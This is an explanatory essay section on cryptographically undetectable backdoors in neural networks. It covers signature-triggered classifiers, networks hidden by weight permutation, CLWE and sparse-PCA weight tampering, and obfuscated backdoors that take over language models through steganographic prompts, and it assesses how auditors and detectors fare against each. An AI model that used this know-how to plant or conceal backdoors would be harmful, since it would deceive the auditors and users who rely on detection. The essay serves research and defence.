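Dual_EC_DRBG differs from a model backdoor in that no trigger changes its behavior. It leaks information to anyone who has the key and sees its output, as a subliminal channel does.

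### One file, many copies

A signer who writes many letters gives the warden many signatures to compare, and a repeated nonce stands out. A model's auditor may have only one file, and downloading it again wouldn't help because every copy is identical. Eggen and colleagues treat detection as a test on a single sample of weights, run by a customer who has no clean model for comparison and can't train one.

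Still, one file contains many numbers, so if a layer's weights are independent random draws, an auditor can look for patterns across them much as the warden looks for patterns across letters. This is harder with trained weights, because they depend on one another in ways that nobody can fully describe.

Copying also creates a risk for the hider. A signer can change methods before the next letter, but a developer can't recall every copy of a published file. Auditors can study the file for years, including with methods invented after its release. If one of them proves that it contains a backdoor, the proof applies to every identical copy.

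### A network hidden inside a network

Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, hid a second network in a public one. They present this as steganography and don't cite Simmons, but their sender, receiver and inspector closely match his prisoners and warden. The inspector sees all the weights and knows both the method and the secret task, but not the key.

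The key determines a permutation, or reordering, of the weights in each layer. The network performs the public task with the weights in their original order and the hidden task with them in the secret order. Training adjusts the shared weights to reduce the total error of both versions. A ResNet50 trained this way classified photographs with 94.36% accuracy and house numbers with 97.96%. Networks trained for just one of these tasks scored 94.45% and 97.94%, so hiding the second network barely changed accuracy on either task.

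Guo and colleagues imagine an industrial spy who smuggles out a company's private model inside a public release. The hidden model is more like a subliminal message than a backdoor because it does nothing until the receiver reorders the weights. Later work includes *Steganography of Steganographic Networks* (2023), which also uses a key to disguise a secret network as an ordinary one. *Purified and Unified Steganographic Network* (2024) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

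Guo and colleagues also claimed to have proved that detecting the hidden network is computationally infeasible. Their theorem is about the more specific problem of deciding whether any reordering of a given network's weights brings its error on given test data for the secret task below a given threshold. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, which means that an efficient method for solving every case would also lead to efficient methods for many other problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

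NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so some instances are probably hard, but typical ones may be easy. Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman designed a cipher around an NP-complete problem in the 1970s, and Adi Shamir broke it a few years later because the instances it produced had a structure that made them easy. Guo and colleagues' proofs use simple linear models built to encode logic and ordering puzzles, and these models have little in common with a trained ResNet50. Showing that a hidden network is hard to detect requires evidence about the instances that the hider will actually create. Goldwasser and colleagues instead rely on problems that cryptographers believe are hard for randomly generated instances.

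The theorem also doesn't quite address the inspector's question. Guo and colleagues took an ordinary network trained only on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and reordered its weights for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, using a standard matching algorithm. The reordered network scored 90.6%, not far below the 92.84% of a network deliberately hidden during training. So an efficient algorithm can find good reorderings even in networks that hide nothing. An inspector who treated any such reordering as proof of guilt would accuse honest developers, unless the error threshold was very strict.

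An inspector could look for other signs instead. In their main experiments, Guo and colleagues stored a separate set of normalisation values (numbers that keep the signals between layers in a steady range) for each key, and they acknowledge that the extra sets would reveal the hidden tasks. So they repeated the experiments with a method that doesn't need the extra sets, and accuracy fell slightly.

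The key may be easier to find than the theorem suggests. Guo and colleagues calculate that a single layer of ResNet50 can have more than $10^{152{,}336}$ permutations, but the sender uses only those that a key can generate. A random 256-bit key would still leave far too many to try. But they suggest that the key could be a memorable password. The inspector could then try likely passwords and see whether any makes the network good at the secret task.

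## Can testing a model find a backdoor that only a key can trigger?

The bank could find a fixed pattern in six digits of cents by running enough loan applications. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how many tests it takes to find a rare trigger. If a random input activates the backdoor with probability $\varepsilon$, a tester needs $1/\varepsilon$ random inputs on average to hit it, and about $3/\varepsilon$ for a 95% chance. For the six digits, that means a million tests on average and three million for a 95% chance, which a computer can run.

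A more careful designer can make triggers so rare that no feasible amount of testing finds one. Goldwasser and colleagues defined undetectable backdoors and then proved that any classifier can be given triggers this rare.

### Train, Backdoor and Activate

The definition uses three efficient procedures. Train is the honest one. It takes examples and returns a classifier $h$, which answers $+1$ (approve) or $-1$ (refuse). Backdoor is what the dishonest firm runs instead, and it returns a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a secret key. Activate takes an input $x$ and the key, and returns a triggered input $x'$ such that

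$$\|x-x'\|\le\gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde h(x')=-\tilde h(x).$$

The first condition requires the change to the input to stay below a limit $\gamma$, and the second requires it to flip the model's answer. In a variant, the key holder chooses the answer.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the classifiers that come out of Backdoor from those that come out of Train. In the black-box version, the tester $A$ can submit any inputs, choosing each one in the light of earlier answers, but sees only the answers. For every efficient $A$, the distinguishing advantage

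$$\left|\Pr[A^{h}=1]-\Pr[A^{\tilde h}=1]\right|$$

must be negligible. Here $A^{h}=1$ means that the tester flags the model after querying $h$. The advantage has to shrink as a security parameter $n$ grows, and $n$ is roughly the length of the key.

A backdoored classifier that meets this definition must be about as accurate as an honestly trained one, because otherwise the tester could tell them apart by measuring accuracy. For the same reason, triggered inputs must almost never occur in ordinary data.

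### A signature as the trigger

In Goldwasser and colleagues' construction, the dishonest firm generates the two keys of a signature scheme and uses the signing key as the backdoor key. It builds the verification key into a component that runs alongside the ordinary classifier. This component treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature on that message. The signature is almost always invalid, and the component then leaves the classifier's answer unchanged, but if the signature is valid, it replaces the answer with the one the key holder wants.

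So the original classifier and the backdoored one agree on every input that doesn't contain a valid signature. Suppose a random input contains one with probability $2^{-128}$. A trillion random tests would then succeed with probability

$$10^{12}\times2^{-128}\approx3\times10^{-27}.$$

A tester who had run a trillion tests every second since the Big Bang would have about one chance in a billion of having found a trigger.

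Until a query contains a valid signature, the backdoored classifier gives exactly the answer the original would have given. Testers therefore can't use those answers to search for the backdoor more efficiently than by guessing at random, whether they concentrate on suspicious approvals, follow small changes in the classifier's confidence, or get another AI model to design the queries.

The proof shows that any successful tester could be used to forge signatures. A forger who has the verification key but not the signing key trains an ordinary classifier. The forger then runs the tester's program, answers its queries with that classifier, and checks each query for a valid signature. The program gets the same answers as it would from the backdoored model until it submits a valid signature, which gives the forger a forgery. The tester's advantage therefore can't be greater than the forger's chance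 of success. If the scheme is secure, that chance is negligible whatever program the tester uses.

The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, since nobody knows a feasible way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from a large enough product. Cryptographers showed by 1990 how to build a secure signature scheme from any one-way function. So if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a corresponding backdoor that is black-box undetectable. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but according to Quanta Magazine all cryptographic protocols rely on them, so a bank that doubted the assumption would also have to doubt the security of its online payments.

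The theorem covers classifiers of text, images or numbers, and any efficient way of choosing queries, including ones that nobody has invented yet. But it requires an input with enough room for a signature. Six decimal digits hold only about 20 bits, which is why the bank could find the pattern by trial and error. Reducing the chance of a lucky guess to $2^{-128}$ would take at least 39 digits that hardly affect the decision. A signature in Ed25519, a widely used scheme, is 512 bits long and would take 155 digits. Few loan forms have that much space, but a photograph or a long document easily does.

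### Why use signatures at all?

A backdoor doesn't need cryptography to defeat a tester who can only run queries. Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simpler backdoor that activates when certain features of the input match a secret random string of $n$ bits. Each failed query rules out just one of the $2^n$ possible strings, so choosing queries cleverly doesn't help. Srivastava proves a similar result for triggers that a random hash function scatters among the inputs. There, $m$ queries find a trigger with probability at most $m\varepsilon$, however the tester chooses them.

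With the simpler backdoor, anyone who reads the network can find the secret string, and anyone who sees enough triggered inputs can work it out. Signatures protect against both, because the network contains only the verification key and old signatures don't help anyone produce new ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues call the second protection non-replicability. They define it by comparing two observers who both have the backdoored model. One of them can also choose as many inputs as an efficient procedure could handle and have the key holder turn each into a triggered input. Each observer tries to produce a pair of similar inputs that the model classifies differently. The backdoor is non-replicable if access to the triggered inputs improves the chance of success by only a negligible amount.

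The definition uses a comparison because many honest classifiers have adversarial examples, which an observer might find without any help. If it required every attempt to fail, it would rule out backdoors in most real models. The observer also has to produce a new triggered input, because otherwise they could succeed by pairing an old one with a slightly different neighbour.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that triggered inputs don't help an observer by showing that an observer without them can imitate one who has them. This observer generates a new signing key and verification key, puts the verification key into the model, and uses the signing key to make as many triggered inputs as needed. Because those inputs don't make it possible to forge another signature, any new pair of inputs the observer then finds must rely on an ordinary weakness in the classifier. That pair will also work on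 the original model, so the observer has found it without the key holder's help.

A customer could still expose the dishonest firm by giving the bank a rigged application. The bank can run it again and get the same approval. If the bank also has the network's verification key, it can check the signature, which almost certainly didn't get there by accident. This would be much better evidence than an adversarial example, because it would show that someone with the signing key had prepared the application. Non-replicability only stops the bank from producing such evidence itself.

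### What an auditor can see

The proof that this backdoor is undetectable applies only to testers who don't look inside the model. Goldwasser and colleagues say they make "no effort to hide the signature scheme" from someone who reads the network. One of them, Michael Kim, told Quanta Magazine that the signature verifier could be a separate piece of code written in Python.

A designer could make the component less obvious. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a network only four layers deep can check signatures from certain schemes based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), so adding the check needn't make a deep network any deeper. They think such a network would look more natural, but couldn't prove it would be undetectable. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) instead uses obfuscation, which scrambles a program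 so that its workings are hard to understand. Quanta Magazine notes that obfuscated code might still look suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues also hide a different kind of backdoor from auditors who read every weight, but only in much simpler networks.

An auditor who finds the verification key still can't activate the backdoor without forging a signature. The signature scheme must prevent the auditor from forging a signature on any message at all, because any triggered input, even a meaningless one, would prove that the backdoor exists. This is a stricter requirement than stopping a criminal from forging a bank transfer, which takes a signature on a particular payment.

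Plain ElGamal signatures, like the ones in the prisoners' example, don't meet this requirement. There the prime was 23, the base was 5 and the public key was 17. Without knowing the secret key, the auditor can calculate

$$x=5\times17=16 \pmod{23}, \qquad y=-16=6 \pmod{22},$$

and take $m=6$ as the message. The signature $(16,6)$ passes the warden's check:

$$5^{6}=8 \quad\text{and}\quad 17^{16}\times16^{6}=2\times4=8 \pmod{23}.$$

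The auditor had no control over the message, which came out as 6. The same trick works with a prime hundreds of digits long. Modern schemes prevent it by signing a hash of the message, a scrambled summary that nobody can feasibly reverse. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem requires a scheme in which nobody without the signing key can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message, or even a new signature on a message that has already been signed.

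Josefsson and Liusvaara (2017), in *RFC 8032*, put the security level of Ed25519 at about 128 bits, so the best known attack should take around $2^{128}$ steps. They add that a sufficiently large quantum computer would break Ed25519. According to the documentation of lib25519, a software library that implements the scheme, two decades of research have changed its security level by only a fraction of a bit.

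That record has been less reassuring since 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the affected schemes, so it isn't clear whether Ed25519 is among them. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers.

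Breaking one signature scheme wouldn't refute the theorem, because a designer could use another, but it could expose backdoors in files that people have already downloaded. An auditor could take the verification key from such a file, forge a signature and demonstrate the backdoor. Anyone else with a copy could do the same, so the backdoor would no longer be limited to the original key holder. A tester who can only run queries would gain much less from the break, because they wouldn't know which verification key to forge signatures for.

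### Trying it on image classifiers

Goldwasser and colleagues' paper is theoretical, but in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built a signature-based backdoor for image classifiers and measured how well it worked. They hid a message and its signature in the least significant bits of the pixels, which changes the colours too little for people to notice.

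They tested ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). With a valid signature in the right place, accuracy fell from 92.29% to 0.80% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.11% to 1.03% on ImageNet. With the signature in the wrong place, the backdoored system scored exactly the same as a clean one. The space requirement also limited the choice of signature scheme. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, enough for an Ed25519 signature but not for one from Dilithium2, a post-quantum scheme whose signatures take about 19,000 bits.

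A company that downloads a model can avoid this attack by loading only the weights into its own copy of ResNet-18, so Ngo and colleagues go too far in concluding that nobody can prevent it under standard assumptions. Their verifier is a separate block of software beside the network, and the weights contain no trace of it. The company would therefore leave the backdoor behind even if it never looked for one. The attack also works only if the system receives the attacker's image unprocessed, because a single misplaced pixel can stop the trigger from working. Defences that blur or otherwise alter every input try to exploit this kind of fragility.

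Auditors who find a signature checker also have reason to be cautious, because it needs explaining but the model's owner may have an innocent explanation. Ngo and colleagues also use the verifier for legitimate purposes, including as a watermark that lets an owner prove ownership. The owner picks 100 images and deliberately assigns them wrong labels. The model gives all 100 of those labels when it receives valid signatures, but without them it gives only 14% on the CIFAR-10 version and none on the ImageNet version.

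Draguns and colleagues (2024) took the idea beyond images by building a comparable mechanism for transformers, the type of network behind most large language models.

A tester might detect Ngo and colleagues' backdoor by timing the model. The black-box definition doesn't cover this because it gives the tester only the model's answers. Extracting a Dilithium2 signature from an ImageNet picture took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying the picture with ResNet-18. The system has to extract a possible signature before it can check it, so ordinary pictures should be slow too. The delay would be harder to notice in a larger model, which takes longer to classify each picture, and Ngo and colleagues expect that better engineering could reduce it.

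A delay of this kind has already exposed a key-triggered backdoor in ordinary software. In early 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan planted one in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems use. It let the holder of one private key run commands on affected machines through OpenSSH, a remote login program. Testers who lacked the key could have tried to log in for years without triggering it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it that March after noticing that logins were using too much processor time.

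## Can a backdoor be hidden from an auditor who reads every weight?

An auditor who reads the weights may find the signature checker, even if they can't trigger the backdoor. But Goldwasser and colleagues also construct two backdoors that are white-box undetectable, meaning that no efficient test can tell the backdoored networks from clean ones, even if the tester has the architecture, every weight and the training data. These networks are much simpler than the ones companies use, and later researchers have tried to extend the result to realistic networks.

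In both constructions, the dishonest firm trains the model with the program and data that the bank chose. It tampers only with the random numbers that the program uses for the first layer of weights. The firm can hand these numbers over afterwards, because no efficient test can distinguish them from honestly generated ones. Simmons' prisoner similarly replaced a random nonce with an encrypted message.

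### A pattern in the random weights

One backdoor is for random Fourier features, a training method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. It produces a network with a single hidden layer. Each hidden unit $i$ has a list of weights $g_i$, one for each input, which the program draws from a bell curve and never changes. Training adjusts only the output weights $w_i$. For an input $x$, the classifier calculates

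$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

Here $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight, and $b_i$ is a random offset. The function sgn turns a positive total into $+1$ (approve) and a negative one into $-1$ (refuse).

This cosine repeats whenever $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ rises by 1, and changes sign whenever it rises by one half. The firm picks a secret key, a small change to the input, and draws the weights $g_i$ so that adding the key to any input raises $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ by roughly a whole number plus one half in every unit, perhaps 3.5 in one and 8.5 in another. All the cosines change sign, so their total does too, and a refusal becomes an approval. This works however the bank fits the output weights, even if it uses a method designed to resist adversarial examples.

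The tampered weights must still look like ordinary draws from a bell curve. To prove that they do, Goldwasser and colleagues rely on a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE). A tester receives many data points, each made up of a list $y$ of $d$ bell-curve numbers and a single number $z$ between 0 and 1. Either every $z$ is random and unrelated to its $y$, or

$$z=c\,\langle y,s\rangle+e \pmod 1,$$

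where $s$ is a secret vector, $c$ is a fixed scale factor of at least about $\sqrt d$, and $e$ is a small random error. "Mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The tester has to decide which kind of data this is. Anyone who knows $s$ can calculate $c\langle y,s\rangle$ and see that it nearly matches $z$ every time. Without $s$, nobody knows an efficient way to decide.

The firm's weights behave like data points whose $z$ is close to one half. As points in $d$-dimensional space, the $g_i$ lie in thin parallel layers, which researchers call "gaussian pancakes". The layers are so close together that the points look like an ordinary cloud when projected onto almost any direction except $s$. Some earlier backdoor detectors look for directions in which data spread out unusually far, but these points spread out almost exactly as far along $s$ as in any other direction.

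Anyone with an efficient detector for this backdoor could use it to solve CLWE. They would turn a batch of CLWE data into first-layer weights, run the rest of the training honestly and give the network to the detector. Its verdict would show which kind of data they had started with. Solving CLWE is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices, a problem that underlies much of post-quantum cryptography.

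### A direction with extra spread

The other backdoor is for a network of ReLU units, which output $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network approves an application if the units' average output exceeds a threshold. This time the hidden problem is sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). A tester receives a set of vectors and must decide which of two distributions they came from:

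$$H_0:\ \mathcal N(0,I)\qquad\text{or}\qquad H_1:\ \mathcal N(0,\,I+\theta vv^{\top}).$$

An honest developer draws the weight vectors from $H_0$, where the entries are independent and standard normal. A dishonest developer draws them from $H_1$, where the vectors have extra variance $\theta$ along a secret direction $v$, which has length 1 and only a few nonzero entries. The key holder triggers the backdoor by adding a multiple of $v$ to the input.

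For example, if $\theta=3$ and an input has length 1 with no component along $v$, the quantity entering each ReLU unit has variance 1 and the average output is about 0.40. Adding $v$ to the input raises the variance to 2 and the average to 0.56 in an untampered network, and to 5 and 0.89 in a tampered one. If the threshold is 0.7, adding $v$ turns a refusal into an approval only in the tampered network.

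A tester with unlimited time could try every possible set of nonzero positions, but with 1,000 inputs and 20 nonzero entries, there are about $3\times10^{41}$ sets. If $\theta$ were large enough, the tester could detect the direction without such a search, so the firm has to keep $\theta$ small.

The belief that sparse PCA is hard rests on the assumed hardness of another problem, planted clique. In this problem, each pair of guests at a party of $n$ are friends with probability one half, and somebody may have added friendships so that $k$ of the guests are all friends with one another. Most theorists believe that no efficient method can tell whether this has happened if $k$ is well below $\sqrt n$. This assumption gives a weaker guarantee than CLWE does because, as Eggen and colleagues point out, the best efficient test's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows but isn't negligible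 in the cryptographic sense.

### What the one-layer backdoors can't do

Goldwasser and colleagues write in their introduction that, under standard assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". For an auditor with the weights, they prove much less. Their two theorems cover networks with one hidden layer whose weights stay fixed after being drawn at random. In the ReLU network, training adjusts only the threshold. Modern networks have many layers, and gradient descent changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive this kind of training.

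No theorem could show that a backdoor can be hidden from a white-box auditor under every training procedure. If a procedure used no random numbers, the data would determine a single honest weight file, and an auditor who could repeat the training would notice any change.

The key is also easy to expose, because subtracting an original application from its triggered version reveals it. The auditor could then take the dot product of the key with each hidden unit's weights in the cosine network. If the network had many more hidden units than inputs and nearly every result fell halfway between two whole numbers, somebody had almost certainly planted the pattern. One matched pair of applications would expose a backdoor that no efficient test could find from the weights alone, but the bank would need to have both versions and suspect they were related.

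A more basic problem is that the key to the cosine network may give its holder no advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength by comparing what the key holder can do with the best that an efficient outsider can do. A strength above 1 means that the key helps. They report that the cosine backdoor's strength is below 1, so efficient outsiders can find stronger adversarial examples than the key gives its holder. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

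In a network with 10,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, for example, an outsider can solve 1,000 linear equations to find a change to $x$ that raises every $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ by exactly one half, which flips all the cosines just as the key does. This change is typically about 0.17 long, and the conditions on $c$ make the key considerably longer.

The outsider's attack must work about equally well on honest and backdoored networks, because otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor efficiently. So the bank's classifier would have been about as easy to fool if the firm had been honest. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that their backdoor needs a far smaller change than naturally occurring adversarial examples, but that comparison doesn't hold for this network. The theorem about detection still holds, but the firm gains little from its secret.

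### Obfuscating the whole network

Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether a backdoor could be white-box undetectable without its triggers revealing it. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues showed that it could, for networks of any depth. They assume that honest developers obfuscate their networks before releasing them, to protect trade secrets and private training data. The honest developer trains a network, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. The dishonest developer does the same but adds a backdoor just before the obfuscation.

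The method uses indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and always give the same outputs, no efficient test can distinguish their obfuscated versions. This alone doesn't hide a backdoor, because a backdoored program gives different outputs from the clean one when someone triggers it.

Kalavasis and colleagues avoid this problem by using a generator that stretches a short random seed into a string twice as long. They add a check to the circuit. The check runs the generator on part of the input and compares the result with a stored string. The backdoor activates only if the two match and the input also contains a valid signature.

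Suppose first that the stored string is truly random. The generator can produce only a tiny fraction of all strings of that length, so almost certainly no seed matches. The check then never succeeds and the circuit behaves exactly like the clean one, so obfuscation hides the presence of the check. Now suppose the firm instead made the string from a seed it knows. The check can now succeed, but no efficient test can distinguish this string from a random one, so none can distinguish the backdoored network from the clean one either. The signature prevents anyone who sees a triggered input from making another.

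Kalavasis and colleagues extend the idea to language models. A trigger can be hidden in the least significant bits of a photograph's pixels, but changing one bit of a written prompt changes a character, so they use steganography to hide the trigger in the prompt's wording. When the model receives such a prompt, a second, malicious model takes over. The prompt is like the prisoner's innocent letter, except that the receiver is a hidden program instead of a friend. The proof assumes that a suitable way to hide messages in text exists.

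Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as "purely theoretical". Cryptographers have good reasons to believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, but Bogdanov and colleagues call it far too inefficient for practical use and object that even the honest networks must contain obfuscated circuits. A bank can therefore refuse every obfuscated network. It would turn away some honest suppliers, but the theorem provides no way for a dishonest supplier to disguise an obfuscated network as an ordinary one.

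Draguns and colleagues' backdoor mechanism for transformers prevents people who have the weights from finding a trigger, without using obfuscation. Eggen and colleagues say, however, that it isn't fully white-box undetectable.

### Adding noise to a trained classifier

Companies usually download networks that somebody has already trained, and nobody knows the distribution of honest weights for these. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, deal with this by creating a reference distribution of their own. They take a clean image classifier and add bell-curve noise to some of the weights in its final layers. They then compare this noisy copy with a backdoored one. If $w$ is a column of the original weights, the two versions are

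$$w'=w+\eta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde w=w+\eta+\xi s,$$

where $\eta$ is the noise, $s$ is a secret sparse direction, and $\xi$ is a random number that varies from column to column. Subtracting $w$ from both and rescaling gives the two sparse PCA hypotheses, with $\theta$ equal to the variance of $\xi$ divided by that of the noise. A detector that separates the backdoored classifier from the noisy copy would therefore solve sparse PCA.

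Choudhary and colleagues tested three kinds of classifier on three image datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). They made ten backdoored classifiers for each of the nine configurations. The table gives average accuracy on ordinary images and the attack success rate, both in per cent.

| Images | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Noise only | Backdoored | Attack success |
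|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 80.0 | 74.1 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 | 90.9 | 85.2 | 75.5 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| SVHN | Vision Transformer | 96.9 | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7 | 88.6 | 80.8 | 75.0 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 |
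| GTSRB | Vision Transformer | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 |

The attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 but was less reliable on the other images. The abstract gives the loss of accuracy as 1.5 to 8 percentage points, but the detailed results range from 0.2 to 9.1.

Three published detectors, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, had a mean distinguishing advantage of 0.12, below the roughly 0.18 that random guessing would average with ten models of each kind. Choudhary and colleagues call 0.12 close to random guessing, which they put at zero. But they ignore the sign of each difference in flagging rates, so a detector scores above zero even when it flags more clean models than backdoored ones. FeatureRE mostly flagged either every model or none. UNICORN may have picked up a weak signal, since it flagged 28 of the 90 backdoored models and 15 of the 90 noisy copies.

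A much simpler test, checking each model's accuracy, would probably have done better. The noise alone lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points, while the backdoor often lowered it by six or more. For ResNet-18 on SVHN, the noisy copies averaged 94.3% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the backdoored models averaged 85.2% with a standard deviation of 5.2. Flagging every model below 93% would have caught most of the backdoored ones and hardly any of the noisy copies.

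Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, but the theorem doesn't rule out catching a backdoored model this way, because it only describes what happens as the layers become wider without limit. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how fast the advantage shrinks without a more precise version of the planted clique conjecture. At the sizes they tested, many of the ConvNet and ResNet-18 models could still be caught by their loss of accuracy. The Vision Transformers lost much less accuracy and would be harder to catch this way.

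### What the original file would reveal

The accuracy test works best for an auditor who has the original classifier and knows how accurate it should be. If the auditor doesn't have the original, a dishonest supplier could advertise the lower accuracy.

With the original, the auditor can also subtract one set of weights from the other. By the theorem, even an auditor who knows $w$ exactly can't efficiently decide whether the remaining noise contains a secret direction, if sparse PCA is hard and the layers are wide enough. But the subtraction would show that somebody had added random noise to selected columns of the final layers. If the file was supposed to be an exact copy of a published model, any difference would be enough to reject it.

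Choudhary and colleagues would reply that a sound detector has to clear the noisy copy, since it has no backdoor and makes essentially the same decisions as the original. (In their tests, the two agreed on between 97.17% and 99.97% of images.) Any detector that caught the backdoored model would then also flag harmless ones. This is a good argument against a detector that has to clear every harmless model, but a customer can be stricter. Harmless steps such as further training and rounding also change weights, but they wouldn't normally leave independent bell-curve noise in a random selection of columns, so a supplier who had added such noise would need to explain why.

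This defence isn't available when the supplier trained the model and kept the only clean copy. But the auditor must then judge whether the file looks like the product of ordinary training, a question the theorem doesn't address. Eggen and colleagues make the same objection, pointing out that the noisy copy is no longer a naturally occurring set of weights. They add that the proof depends on ReLU units, while many modern networks use smoother alternatives.

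### Strengthening what the network has learned

Instead of adding noise and choosing a random direction, Eggen and colleagues use a direction the network has already learned. A classifier that can tell ships from trucks, for example, has a direction in its internal calculations that separates the two. The researchers find this direction, keep only its largest entries, and adjust the weights so that the network responds to it more strongly. A suitable trigger then pushes a picture of a ship across the boundary, and the network classifies it as a truck. The backdoored network has the same architecture as the clean one and differs from it only in the output layer.

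The experiments tested ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, using 16 combinations of network, original class and target class. The attack succeeded 85% to 100% of the time, and Neural Cleanse detected none of the backdoors. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by up to nine percentage points for ResNet18 and up to three for the Vision Transformer.

The backdoor contributed little to some of that success, because the same triggers also worked on the clean networks, though less often. For one pair of blood cell types, the success rate on the Vision Transformer rose from 0% to 89% after the backdoor was added. For cars and trucks it rose only from 91% to 95%, so an attacker could have used an ordinary adversarial example without changing the weights.

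Eggen and colleagues conjecture that this backdoor is undetectable but can't prove it, because the sparse PCA argument requires a random secret direction and theirs isn't random. An auditor can estimate their direction by looking for directions that separate classes. They assume the auditor also knows how much the attacker strengthened it. They expect that the auditor still couldn't detect the backdoor in some settings, but they can't yet say which.

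An auditor could compare the weights with pure noise. The Marchenko–Pastur law predicts how much a random matrix should vary in different directions, so a planted direction might stand out beyond the predicted range, but useful learned features do too. An auditor who could train many clean networks could measure how strong such features usually are, but the conjecture doesn't cover this auditor. Eggen and colleagues' results show that the backdoor survives several existing tests. This is weaker evidence than a reduction to a hard problem, because someone may invent a better test.

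### How far to trust the hard problems

A reduction shows that a backdoor is hard to detect only if the problem it relies on is hard to solve, and AI has recently become good at attacking such problems. Bogdanov and colleagues wrote in 2026 that neural networks had never compromised a standardised cryptographic scheme and weren't expected to. That expectation looked out of date by December, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced the weaknesses in internet cryptography.

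Those weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, several of which also rest on lattice problems. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who relies on CLWE, but the two companies didn't mention CLWE. Separate lattice results that Anthropic shared with outside cryptographers in November provide more direct evidence. According to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), Anthropic found a new quantum attack on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularities that make encryption more efficient. The attack is far too slow to threaten current standards. It would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions.

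Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the theory behind them. CIRG treats this as meaningful evidence that cryptography based on unstructured lattices is secure. CLWE is at least as hard as problems on arbitrary lattices, so an attack that works only on structured lattices wouldn't break it. The case for CLWE's hardness is therefore somewhat stronger than it was a year ago.

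The planted clique conjecture has had less testing of this kind. Theorists have studied it for decades, but no internet encryption standard depends on it, so fewer people have a practical reason to attack it. Researchers already have methods for sparse PCA that are faster than exhaustive search, though still too slow to count as efficient. Even long-standing conjectures can turn out to be false. CIRG mentions that OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve.

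Newer schemes are riskier still. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how an AI model helped researchers significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack doesn't affect any production systems.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), hopes that AI attacks on hard problems will leave people with well-founded confidence in the ones that survive. He allows for two bad outcomes: AI might undermine every hard problem, or we might live in "Minicrypt", the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a possible world in which one-way functions exist but public-key encryption doesn't. The black-box backdoors would still work in Minicrypt, because digital signatures need only one-way functions. The CLWE backdoor wouldn't, because cryptographers know how to build public-key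 encryption from CLWE. Kalavasis and colleagues' method wouldn't work either, because it relies on obfuscation, which also gives public-key encryption when combined with one-way functions.

Even if the CLWE assumption is sound, it hides the backdoor only in large enough networks. In a loan classifier with five numerical inputs, the backdoor would be hidden in only five dimensions, which a computer could search directly. A photograph provides thousands of inputs, but the theorem doesn't give the number needed.

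## Can a backdoor be hidden from an auditor with unlimited computing power?

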